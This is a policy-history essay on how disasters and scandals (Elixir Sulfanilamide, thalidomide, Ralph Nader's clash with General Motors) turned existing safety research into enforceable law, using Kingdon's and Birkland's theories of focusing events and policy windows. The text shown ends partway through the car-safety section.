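# Disasters and scandals that turned safety research into legal requirements

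## How a shocking event can turn research into a rule

Many of the safety duties governments impose on industry date from the months or years after a disaster or scandal. Researchers had usually developed the methods behind those duties earlier, and in some cases companies or public bodies had used them for years before any regulator or court could require them. Uptake, the step by which a research method becomes an enforceable requirement, interests both historians of particular industries and political scientists, who ask why governments act on some problems and not others.

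In an early example, James Lind, an eighteenth-century British naval surgeon, tested remedies for scurvy on twelve sailors with similar cases. He gave them all the same diet and each of six pairs a different remedy, including cider, vinegar and seawater. Of the two men who ate oranges and lemons, one recovered within six days and the other soon felt well enough to nurse the rest. Lind published the result in 1753, but the British Navy did not begin supplying citrus to its ships until 1795. Junod writes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history written for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that people already considered the findings important when Lind published them, so obscurity cannot fully explain the 42-year delay.

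Modern cases are better documented. New legal requirements followed thalidomide, Ralph Nader's clash with General Motors, the Cerritos air collision, the discovery of faked toxicology data and Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and in each case the relevant method was already partly developed. The pattern also comes up in current debates over AI, where some people hope that a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe, would prompt governments to act.

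### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He meant a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem, though he also counted a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) replaced this loose definition with one that researchers could measure events against. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It can reasonably be called harmful, or it reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

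DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argue in *During Disaster* that the COVID-19 pandemic falls outside the definition despite the death toll, because the disease spread over months, had no single location and did not surprise the experts. A scandal can meet the definition even if nobody has been injured yet. The discovery of falsified test results, for example, reveals a possible harm to everyone who relied on them, and the news can break in a day.

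Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract or what it will lead to. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Birkland links this to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarized political arena.

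Kingdon's wider theory helps to explain such differences. He described policymaking as three largely separate streams. The problem stream contains the problems competing for policymakers' attention. Statistics and reviews of existing programs also feed this stream, but Kingdon thought they often needed a push, which a focusing event can provide. The policy stream contains the solutions that officials, researchers and interest groups have developed and want adopted. The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of organized interests and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

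A policy window opens when the streams meet. For a short time, people pay close attention to a problem, a workable solution is available, and policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to choose it. A bill that had been stuck for years can then pass. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often moves to another problem and most windows close unused. They conclude that advocates may need to prepare a solution in advance, since a legislature that starts from nothing will probably still be considering its options when interest fades. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues make a similar point about policy entrepreneurs, people who work to connect solutions to problems. One condition for their success is that their preferred solution exists before they draw attention to the problem.

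Passing a law after a shocking event does not prove that anyone learned from it. DeLeo and his co-authors point out that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programs, without any close look at whether those programs work.

### Which rules bind

Whether a method is compulsory depends on the kind of rule it appears in. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An agency issues regulations under powers that statutes grant, and these regulations also have the force of law.

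*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, describes an American dispute over fruit in the 1930s that shows how much the force of law can matter. Growers sprayed their orchards with insecticides containing lead and arsenic, and some residue stayed on the fruit. The FDA set maximum amounts by administrative order, but these limits did not bind the courts at the time. If a grower contested a case, the agency had to show that the fruit exceeded the limit and then persuade a jury that so small a quantity of poison was dangerous. Bills then before Congress would have given the limits the force of law, so the agency would have had to prove only that the fruit exceeded them. The apple growers' association fought the change for years.

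A technical standard is a specification that an expert body writes, often with industry taking part. Following it is voluntary until a statute or regulation adopts it. In the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, for example, Congress adopted the drug standards published in the US Pharmacopeia and the National Formulary.

Guidance is advice, and ignoring it does not by itself break the law. Shortly before the Second World War, FDA scientists published an outline of sound trial design and data analysis in the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA). Junod reports that a disclaimer described the outline as "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation".

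A requirement here means a duty that a regulator or court can enforce. It can come from a statute, a regulation, or a standard that the law has made binding. Guidance alone cannot create an enforceable duty, though a company that wants an agency's approval may be unwise to ignore the agency's advice.

### Readiness and fit

Cases as different as a drug and an aircraft collision can be compared by how far the method had advanced by the day of the event, using four stages. In the first, researchers have shown that the method works. In the second, someone has tried it under ordinary working conditions. In the third, an expert body has written it down as a standard. In the fourth, a bill or draft regulation containing it is already pending. Methods do not always go through these stages in order, and a method may be further along in one country than in another.

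Fit is the extent to which the new requirement would have prevented the harm that prompted it. If the harm would still have occurred with the requirement in force and obeyed, the fit is poor. Such a requirement may still do a great deal of good by preventing unrelated harms, but the event is then a weak argument for it.

The four steps and the test of fit were devised to compare these cases and do not come from Kingdon or Birkland. Placing a case on the scale takes judgment, and people who know an industry well could reasonably place it a step higher or lower.

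### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

A 1937 poisoning in the United States provides a short test of the yardstick. Sulfanilamide, the first sulfa drug, was very effective against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and in early September the firm began sending out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

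*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, reports that more than 100 people in fifteen states died. Cavers, writing about a year after the deaths, put the number at 73 or more and perhaps over 90. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. Almost the entire FDA field force, 239 inspectors and chemists, searched for the bottles. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

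The FDA had a legal basis for this work only because the label called the product an elixir. An elixir is by definition an alcoholic solution, and the product contained no alcohol, so Massengill had misbranded it. If the firm had sold it as a "solution", the agency could not have brought a charge, because selling an untested and lethal medicine was not in itself illegal.

By then a bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress for more than four years. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, had started the work in the spring of 1933, and officials of the FDA and the Department of Agriculture drafted the text with a few outside advisers, including Cavers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it on June 12, 1933, and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand. Makers of proprietary medicines fought the FDA's power to seize the same product in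 many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and in June 1936 the House sided with the Commission by 190 votes to 70, which ended the bill's chances in that Congress.

Congress moved faster after the deaths. Before the end of 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill that would have barred a drug from the interstate market until the government had found that it was not unsafe. Drugs that experts generally recognized as safe were exempt. The Senate passed the bill without debate in May 1938. A House committee put a similar clause into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938. The new Act required a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, including "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". The government had sixty days to respond, which it could extend to 180, and the company could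 sell the drug if it heard nothing within the first sixty.

In its official history, the FDA credits the public outcry over the deaths with reshaping the drug provisions and propelling the whole bill through Congress. Cavers agreed that the tragedy was "directly responsible" for the new-drug clause, but he gave little support to the claim that it got the bill passed. He wrote that throughout the five years there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. He thought even the manufacturers were afraid to kill the bill outright and worked for a weak law instead. They depended on the good will of consumers, and defeating the bill might have left the public suspicious and brought on another campaign.

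Cavers had helped draft the bill and called himself a biased judge. His confidence deserves some caution, since a bill that had failed in two Congresses could have failed in a third. The bill still met opposition after the deaths. In the spring of 1938, apple growers persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court suspend the new regulations, and the Secretary of Agriculture replied that he would rather keep the old law than accept the bill with that clause. House and Senate negotiators softened the clause in June. The deaths seem to have settled the question of new drugs almost without argument, but left the other disputes over the bill much as they had been.

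Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine what scholars call the tragedy narrative of regulation, in which a dramatic event arouses public opinion and the outcry drives elected officials to regulate. They note that this narrative has become a commonplace. The history of the 1938 Act supports the narrative's dramatic event and eventual regulation better than its public outcry. Newspapers and radio stations did carry warnings about the elixir, but Cavers thought the most striking feature of the Act's history was that the bill never attracted wide public attention. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

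The tragedy changed the argument that officials could make. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, said publicly that his agency could pursue a mass poisoning only on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and he named other recent drugs that had killed or blinded people. Both houses of Congress asked for a report on the deaths. The Department of Agriculture's reply presented them as an avoidable tragedy that called for a change in the law, according to *Drugs that will take little lives*, an account from MDDUS, a British medical defence organization. Daniel Carpenter's later history of the FDA traces how the agency's officials exploited such opportunities to enlarge their influence, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in Reason. The most important power they gained was the power to keep a new drug off the market.

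When the deaths occurred, the groundwork for a premarket safety rule was only partly in place. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have exposed the danger. Since 1905, the AMA had also run a voluntary scheme in which a council of specialists evaluated drugs before they reached doctors and gave a seal to those it accepted. But nobody had put a premarket safety check into the pending bill. Its drafters in 1933 had worked within the existing system, in which the FDA policed products already on sale. Cavers believed that Congress would have rejected anything more ambitious, and he doubted that a comprehensive licensing system was yet workable. Within a few weeks of the deaths, Copeland had introduced a narrower check that applied only to new drugs.

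Cavers conceded that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions of the bill. They would have given the FDA a sounder reason to seize the bottles, but only after people had started taking the medicine. By contrast, the clause that Congress added would very probably have stopped the elixir, since any serious safety test would have revealed the poison. Some doubt remains because the Act did not say which tests a company had to perform, and because a company could sell its drug if the government did not respond.

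The elixir raises two questions that also apply to thalidomide and the later cases. The first is whether the requirement would have come without the event, perhaps some years later or in a weaker form. A pending proposal with good prospects suggests that it would have. The second is whether the method had to be ready, and if so how ready, or whether legislators can impose a duty first and leave researchers to work out how to meet it.

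## Thalidomide and controlled drug trials, 1961–1970

The 1938 Act let the FDA keep an unsafe drug off the market, but it did not expressly require a company to prove that its drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Companies had to meet it by running controlled trials, which test a treatment against a comparison group and take steps to limit bias. Medical researchers had already been running such trials for more than a decade, and a Senate bill to regulate drug companies more tightly had been pending since 1961. Congress passed the bill because of the birth defects, but a trial of whether thalidomide worked would almost certainly have missed them.

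### The application and the birth defects

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the sedative thalidomide in the late 1950s. It seemed safer than phenobarbital, an older sedative that patients could easily overdose on, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history and effects, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961.

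The American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, applied to the FDA on September 12, 1960, to sell the drug as Kevadon. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency only weeks earlier. The FDA historian John Swann describes what followed in an agency interview, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kelsey returned the application as incomplete within the sixty days that the law allowed, because much of the clinical evidence consisted of testimonials and Merrell had supplied no data on long-term toxicity. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition in the hands and feet. She had studied during the Second World War how drugs cross the placenta and affect the fetus, and she now asked Merrell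 for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the Commissioner, but her superiors supported her.

Hooper and Henderson (2024) write in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an article critical of the FDA, that Kelsey had mislaid part of Merrell's file and kept asking for more information partly to hide the loss. Their evidence is the recollection of one man who worked with her after she left the FDA.

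Doctors in Europe and Australia linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961. *Teratology*, a history of research into birth defects, credits the German scientist Wiedemann with the first published warning, a September 1961 paper on the rising number of babies with missing or stunted limbs. The pediatrician Widukind Lenz sent questionnaires to the babies' parents and doctors to look for the cause. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about a fifth of the mothers at first mentioned taking thalidomide. When Lenz asked about the drug by name, half of the parents reported its use. He told Chemie Grünenthal of his suspicion on November 15 and a meeting of pediatricians on November 20. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently reached the same conclusion. The drug soon left the German market, and Merrell withdrew its American application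 in March 1962.

By then thousands of Americans had already taken thalidomide. The law allowed a company to send an unapproved drug to doctors for investigation, and the FDA had assumed that a few dozen doctors were involved. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 of them. They gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, often without saying that it was experimental, and some of the doctors were unsure whether it was. Swann reports that over 600 of these patients were pregnant, while Tantibanchachai reports at least 207. The FDA eventually identified 17 American babies with thalidomide defects. Swann attributes about ten of these cases to Merrell's samples and about seven to tablets that parents had brought from abroad.

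### Kefauver's bill and the July leak

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been investigating the drug industry because he believed that drug prices were too high. Tobbell, in *Allied Against Reform*, a history of the industry's political alliance with physicians, dates the start of his hearings to December 1959. Junod gives 1958, but Swann and a second agency history, the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, also give 1959.

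The hearings turned to the quality of drug research almost by accident, when companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, including clinical trials, and senators began to ask what that research was like. Junod quotes William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, as saying that the industry had "stepped right into the bear trap". Goodrich, who had seen the applications, recalled that a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians and get back letters saying that eight patients had tried the drug and all "got along fine". A former medical director of the drug company Squibb testified that failures were a normal part of research, but that companies "market so many of their failures".

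Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 to limit drug patents, in the hope of lowering prices, and to require companies to prove their drugs effective. The industry, the AMA and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. Hugh Hussey, who chaired the AMA's board, argued that only the treating physician could judge whether a drug was effective for a particular patient. Tobbell describes the bill as "all but dead" before news of thalidomide reached the American public.

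That news took surprisingly long to have any effect. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had seen affected babies in Europe, told Kelsey and a colleague about them and then informed Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but other newspapers did not pursue the story. In July Kefauver and his staff leaked the story, with Kelsey as its heroine, to the *Washington Post*, which ran Morton Mintz's article on the front page. A former FDA employee's review in Asterisk of Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency quotes Carpenter's view that Kelsey's fame began with "a carefully timed leak". Carpenter gives less weight to the catastrophe than to the FDA and its allies in Congress, who had a bill waiting and shaped how the public understood the events.

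The dates support him. Birkland's definition requires policymakers and the public to learn of an event at the same time, but at least some officials and members of Congress knew about the birth defects months before most Americans did. The facts had little effect in April and much more in July, when newspapers had an American near miss to report and a named official to praise.

In August President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal and warned Americans at a press conference that they might still have the drug in their medicine cabinets. Hooper and Henderson note that within a few weeks Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak. Kefauver added provisions that the FDA had drafted with thalidomide in mind. Both houses passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously on October 2, 1962, and Kennedy signed them on October 10. The final law did not include the price controls Kefauver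 had started with.

The disaster seems to have mattered more here than in 1938, when Cavers had expected some law to pass anyway. Kelsey recalled that years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away". Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that attention to a single notorious drug can hide the older institutional history behind a reform. Here that history includes three years of hearings and a much longer period of research on how to test drugs.

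### What researchers and regulators had ready

The best-known early controlled trial took place after the war, when the British epidemiologist A. Bradford Hill tested streptomycin, a new antibiotic, against tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for every patient, so Hill's team randomly assigned patients either to receive it or to join a control group. Random assignment also removed a familiar source of bias, since doctors tended to choose their healthier patients for a new treatment. American researchers had ample streptomycin and could treat more patients effectively, but their results were less conclusive.

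The streptomycin trial was not double-blind, so patients and researchers knew who was getting the drug. Streptomycin had to be injected, and the researchers did not want to give the control group useless injections. The results, published in 1948, were clear enough without blinding.

Hill and North American colleagues such as Harry Gold of Cornell Medical School then worked out general rules for testing drugs. Researchers should select patients by formal criteria and randomly assign them to treatment and control groups. Neither patients nor researchers should know who is receiving the drug. Researchers should give doses on a fixed schedule, make observations at regular intervals, and use objective measurements where possible.

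Few drug studies met these standards. In 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins, told Kefauver's subcommittee that properly controlled drug comparisons were "almost impossible to find". He also called it "shocking" that patients could receive experimental drugs before any FDA regulation applied. The AMA had ended its voluntary seal of acceptance in 1955, which removed one of the few outside checks on a company's evidence. Some drug companies had begun using randomized trials before 1962, according to Asterisk, but nothing required the others to do so.

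The controlled trial had clearly reached the second step of the four-step scale, since researchers had used it to test several kinds of drug under ordinary medical conditions. It had partly reached the third, because experts had published rules for running such trials, but no official body had made those rules a standard. Kefauver's bill put the general duty to prove efficacy at the fourth step.

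It is debatable how new that duty was, since Carpenter sees the FDA as already judging efficacy before 1962. In *Reputation and Power*, an outline of his book, Carpenter (2007) dates the "ambiguous emergence" of American drug regulation to the years from 1947 to 1961. Junod cites a draft of the same book for the doctrine that "safety implies efficacy". As Ralph Smith of the FDA's Bureau of Medicine put it in the 1950s, a drug is unsafe if no possible benefit offsets the harm it might do. The agency rejected many worthless drugs for cancer and diabetes on this reasoning, because a patient who relied on one might go without an effective treatment.

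Junod accepts that this happened but describes regulation under the 1938 Act as fairly limited. In her account, the FDA could block a drug or ask for more data, but it could not require standardized trials. The two accounts are compatible if the doctrine applied mainly to drugs for deadly diseases, as the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of historical posters, suggests. A review after 1962 found that many other drugs had reached the market without good evidence that they worked. The new law therefore required officials to judge the effectiveness of every drug, which they had previously done only for some.

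### "Adequate and well-controlled"

The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" that a drug would have the effect its maker claimed. This is a fairly low standard in American law, and Congress could have chosen a stricter one, such as a preponderance of the evidence. A new drug did not have to be better than existing drugs, and the evidence did not have to convince every expert.

In a last-minute compromise, negotiators agreed to the law's demanding standard that the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts. Junod, citing Richard Harris's account of the negotiations, writes that the industry did not fully appreciate the phrase when it agreed to it. But a lawyer for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the FDA's parent department, remarked that the wording "gives us all kinds of power – especially the word 'adequate'".

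The law did not define either term. Congressional testimony had indicated minimum requirements, including control groups, random assignment and standard criteria for judging whether a treatment had worked. Congress left the rest to experts in the field. Legislators could therefore impose the duty without settling technical disputes they were poorly equipped to judge, but for several years companies had little idea what the FDA would accept. They mostly found out from the letters rejecting their applications. Robert Temple, an FDA physician, told Bren, who wrote about the period for the agency, that most people did not know how to do controlled trials when the law first required them.

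The FDA learned much of what it needed from a review of old drugs. The amendments applied the new standard to every drug the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938, and about 4,000 of these were still on sale. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to examine them, and the project became the Drug Efficacy Study. Thirty panels, each with six experts, assessed a total of about 3,400 formulations with some 16,000 approved uses. The panels drew on company data, published research and their own experience. They finished in 1969 and found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

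Removing the failed drugs from the market was harder. A court blocked the FDA's attempt to withdraw Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, and the agency faced a possible formal hearing for every drug on the list. Herbert Ley, who had led its Bureau of Medicine and later became Commissioner, backed a different approach. Regulations published in September 1969 and May 1970 specified what an adequate and well-controlled study had to contain. A company could compare its drug with a placebo, no treatment, another active drug or, in some cases, records of earlier patients. Uncontrolled studies did not count as evidence of effectiveness. To get a hearing to defend an old drug, a company had to offer positive results from at least two studies that met these requirements.

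The courts upheld the rules. By the end of 1971 the FDA had considered dozens of requests for hearings and found none justified, largely because few studies from before 1962 met the new definition. More than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations eventually left the market. In 1984, with its review nearly finished, the FDA judged that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work.

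Congress required controlled drug trials in 1962, when the method was only partly standardized. The precise, enforceable version of the requirement came eight years later, after the FDA had studied thousands of poor trials.

### Whether the law would have prevented the harm

Hooper and Henderson center their case against the amendments on the fact that thalidomide worked as a sedative. The drug's problem was safety, but Congress responded with a rule about efficacy, even though the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 Act. They quote the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believed that the 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. The strain of rodent that would have revealed the danger was not in common use, and a drug application of ordinary size might have included too few newborns to reveal the defects.

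They are right about efficacy trials. An efficacy trial of a sedative measures whether patients sleep better. Such a trial could have exposed thalidomide's birth defects only if it had enrolled women in early pregnancy and followed them until they gave birth, which the new law did not require.

Besides requiring proof of efficacy, the amendments included provisions relevant to the American thalidomide cases. About ten of the 17 affected babies had been exposed through Merrell's loosely supervised samples. Congress now required doctors testing a drug to supervise its use personally and barred them from passing it to other investigators. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added a requirement that patients give informed consent, with some exceptions. Companies had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people. The law also ended the rule that let a company start selling a drug if the agency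 missed its review deadline. If these provisions had been in force and obeyed in 1960, far fewer pregnant women would probably have received thalidomide without knowing it was experimental.

Part of this change did not need a new statute. On August 10, 1962, two months before the signing, the FDA used its powers under the 1938 Act to propose that companies complete laboratory and animal tests before giving a new drug to people. The agency could have proposed this years earlier, but it seems to have gained the confidence, or the political cover, to do so because of thalidomide.

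### Tests for birth defects

The requirement that best fits the global thalidomide disaster, testing drugs for harm to the fetus, was introduced separately. *Protecting Children from Environmental Toxins* traces it to guidelines on teratology, the study of birth defects, that the FDA developed in 1965. The guidelines called for tests in two animal species because thalidomide caused gross defects in rabbits but not in rats. Japan also set guidelines for testing reproductive toxicity in 1965, according to *Evolution of genotoxicity test methods in Japan*.

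Animal tests for birth defects were much less developed in 1962 than the controlled trial. Kelsey and others had shown that drugs could cross the placenta, and the FDA had published advice on toxicity testing in 1949, but that advice concerned chemicals in food. Researchers did not yet know which animals would respond to a drug like thalidomide. According to Tobbell, the industry's trade association set up a Commission on Drug Safety in the summer of 1962, and one of its 17 subcommittees studied malformations before birth. The method had barely reached the first step on the four-step scale, and researchers learned much of what they needed to design the tests from the disaster itself.

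A rule that required tests only on rats would not have caught the harm thalidomide caused. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) uses this weakness to attack the whole system of animal testing, and calls the 1962 amendments an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". The argument has some force against the belief that animal tests in general would have prevented the disaster, but less against the 1965 guidelines, which included a second species to catch what rats had missed. A company that tested thalidomide on pregnant rabbits would very probably have seen the defects.

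Even so, the guidelines focused on the kind of harm that had prompted them, gross physical abnormalities, and did not require tests for effects on an animal's behavior or developing brain. Britain and Japan added behavioral tests in the mid-1970s, after mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. *Comprehensive Search for Genes Involved in Thalidomide Teratogenicity* reports that the international guideline on reproductive toxicity first explicitly allowed alternatives to animal tests in 2020, though it did not specify which ones.

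### Britain and West Germany

Other countries also passed laws requiring proof that medicines were safe and effective, but Britain and West Germany, where thalidomide had been sold widely, moved more slowly than the United States. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, to which companies submitted their products voluntarily. The Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory. West Germany's first general medicines law, passed in 1961 just before the disaster became public, required companies to register their drugs but not to prove that they worked. A new Act in 1976 introduced a full system of approval before sale.

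The size of the harm cannot explain this order, since the United States had 17 known cases out of a worldwide total of probably around 10,000. But the United States already had a bill before Congress and an agency that had reviewed new drugs since 1938, while West German legislators had only just finished legislating on drugs. Three countries are too few to show that the pending bill made the difference, but the comparison fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

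### The cost in new drugs

The most persistent objection to the amendments is that they deprived patients of useful medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new chemical entities approved after 1962 with a projection of how many would have been approved without the amendments. According to Hooper and Henderson, his 1973 study found that approvals were 61% below the projection. Tantibanchachai reports an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after.

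Some people in the industry had predicted this. In 1963 the medical director of Eli Lilly said the number of investigators registered with his company had halved in two years because doctors would not put up with the paperwork. The head of medical research at Lederle Laboratories said his firm had closed "a lot of projects". Both men had an interest in weaker rules, but a survey of medical schools that year also found little enthusiasm among academic researchers. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, links the idea of the "orphaned" drug to the costly trials that the amendments required.

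The fall in approvals harmed patients only if the missing drugs would have worked, and the Drug Efficacy Study suggests that many would not have. Peltzman considered this explanation but rejected it because he thought the decline looked like the result of an arbitrary quota, which would have kept out good drugs along with bad ones. Hooper and Henderson go further and suggest that patients may now have about 60% fewer good new drugs than they otherwise would have. Their figure depends on the missing drugs being as good as those that reached the market, and on Peltzman's projection being reliable for several later decades. They concede that nobody knows the exact number.

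Other replies question whether the market would have achieved the law's aims without it. According to a 1977 article in the Cato Institute's archive, manufacturers made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States. Alan Goldhammer, who had worked in the drug industry, replied to Henderson's summary of the article on Econlib that insurers want someone to show that a drug works before they pay for it. Another reader answered that private firms could sell that information. Goldhammer doubted they would do it as efficiently as the FDA and compared them to bond-rating agencies, whose record he thought poor.

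*Need for NAMs* (2026), a review of why drugs fail in development, also notes the argument that strict rules push companies to choose their candidates more carefully, which raises each drug's chance of approval. The Asterisk reviewer accepts that the FDA's evidence standards have sometimes made drug development needlessly expensive, but argues that the agency also spread a reliable method through an industry that had been slow to adopt it. The delay in approvals relative to Europe, a common complaint in the 1970s, has since disappeared. The reviewer credits much of the improvement to the fees that companies began paying in 1992, which allowed the FDA to hire more staff. The requirement to prove efficacy stayed in force throughout, so the delay, at least, came from how the agency was funded and run.

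## Ralph Nader, General Motors and the first car safety standards, 1965–1972

Car design became a national issue in the United States because of a book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and because General Motors (GM) hired detectives to investigate its author, a young lawyer named Ralph Nader. No single crash led to the car safety law of 1966. People had been dying on the roads for decades, a few at a time and all over the country. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) reports that 28,183 people were killed in cars and light trucks in 1960 and 39,130 in 1966.

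Kingdon's definition of a focusing event, which included powerful symbols, suits this case better than Birkland's stricter one. The largest company in the country had been caught spying on a critic, and many people took this as a sign of how it treated its customers. Neither the book nor the investigation fits Birkland's definition very well, because the book described harm that had built up slowly and the investigation injured nobody on the road.

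### What researchers knew about surviving a crash

American road safety campaigns had long concentrated on drivers. According to Bunch and Kubacki (1978), in *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*, carmakers built on this idea by arguing that if careful driving prevented accidents, they had to make cars safe for normal use but had no duty to design them for a crash. The public and the courts accepted the argument.

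A few researchers assumed that crashes would keep happening and studied what injured people in them. Hugh De Haven, who had survived an air collision while training as a pilot in the First World War, collected cases of people who had lived through long falls. In 1942 he published an analysis of falls from 50 to 150 feet, estimating the forces from the height of each fall and how far the ground or roof had given way. He concluded that the body could briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force was spread over a large area. He thought better-designed structures could save many lives in aircraft and cars.

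John Stapp, an Air Force physician, tested human limits on himself by riding rocket sleds that braked violently while a harness held him in his seat. In his last run, in December 1954, he stopped from more than 600 miles an hour in little over a second and briefly experienced more than 40 times the force of gravity. He had bleeding in his eyes but recovered. His tests showed that a person in a strong restraint could survive a very severe stop.

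De Haven's group at Cornell University's medical college began by studying aircraft crashes and extended its work to cars in the early 1950s. Its Automotive Crash Injury Research program collected police and medical reports from several states and recorded which part of the car had caused each injury. Steering columns, instrument panels and windshields were common causes. People thrown out of the car were far more likely to die than those who stayed inside, which was a strong argument for better door locks and for seat belts.

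Crash reports could not show how large the forces had been, so engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, crashed cars at known speeds with instruments and dummies inside. Researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit used cadavers to find out how hard a blow the skull could take.

William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, studied road deaths as an epidemiologist would study a disease. He and a colleague compared drivers killed in New York City crashes with drivers who passed the same places at similar times, and found that heavy drinking was much more common among the dead. Haddon also argued that the direct cause of an injury is energy reaching the body faster than the body can absorb it. On this view, a government could reasonably target both drunk driving, to prevent some crashes, and hard dashboards, to make others less harmful.

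### Safety equipment on government cars

The carmakers knew about much of this work. According to Bunch and Kubacki, GM set up a safety department around 1950, Chrysler did so around 1952, and Ford appointed a safety engineer in 1955. Robert McNamara, then a senior manager at Ford, thought the government might step in if the industry did not deal with accidents. Kahane dates the first optional factory-installed lap belts to 1956. But when styling and safety conflicted, the carmakers nearly always chose styling. Managers believed talk of safety hurt sales and that buyers would not pay for safer designs, and the industry spent very little on safety research.

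In 1956 Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama began holding hearings on car safety. Their most important result was a 1964 law requiring certain safety devices on every car the federal government bought. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, wrote the specifications. Its first list had 17 items, including padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorbed some of the force of an impact. A carmaker could refuse to install them, but it would lose federal orders.

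By October 1966 the list had grown to 26 features. A minister who was asked about them in the British Parliament said that British regulations already covered five of the most significant ones and that most British-built cars already had the majority of the rest (Hansard, 1966).

Government purchasing also let regulators try out a specification before imposing it on everyone. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, advised the GSA to write advanced standards again so that the Department of Transportation could draw on its experience when preparing stricter rules for all vehicles.

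On the four-step scale, crash protection was further along in 1965 than the controlled drug trial had been in 1961. Researchers had shown how several devices worked, some cars already had them, and a federal agency had included them in its standards for buying cars. Some states had also begun to require seat belts. The only step left was a general legal requirement for carmakers to install such devices.

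### The book and the detectives

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in 1965. In July, GM's executives testified that the company had earned $1.7 billion the year before. They could identify only about $1.25 million spent on safety research.

*Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on November 30, 1965. Its first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a small GM car with its engine in the back. Nader argued that the models built from 1960 to 1963 could become unstable in a turn, even at moderate speed, and crash. Most of the book was about the industry as a whole. Nader drew on crash research to argue that companies knew how to protect people in the "second collision", when an occupant hits the inside of the car, and had chosen not to.

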